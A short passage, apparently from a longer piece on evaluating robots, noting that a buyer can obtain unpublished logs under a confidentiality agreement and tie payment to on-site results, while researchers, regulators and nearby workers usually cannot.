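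A manufacturer considering buying such a robot can ask for the unpublished logs under a confidentiality agreement and make payment depend on results at its own station. Researchers, regulators and the people who work next to the robot usually have neither option.
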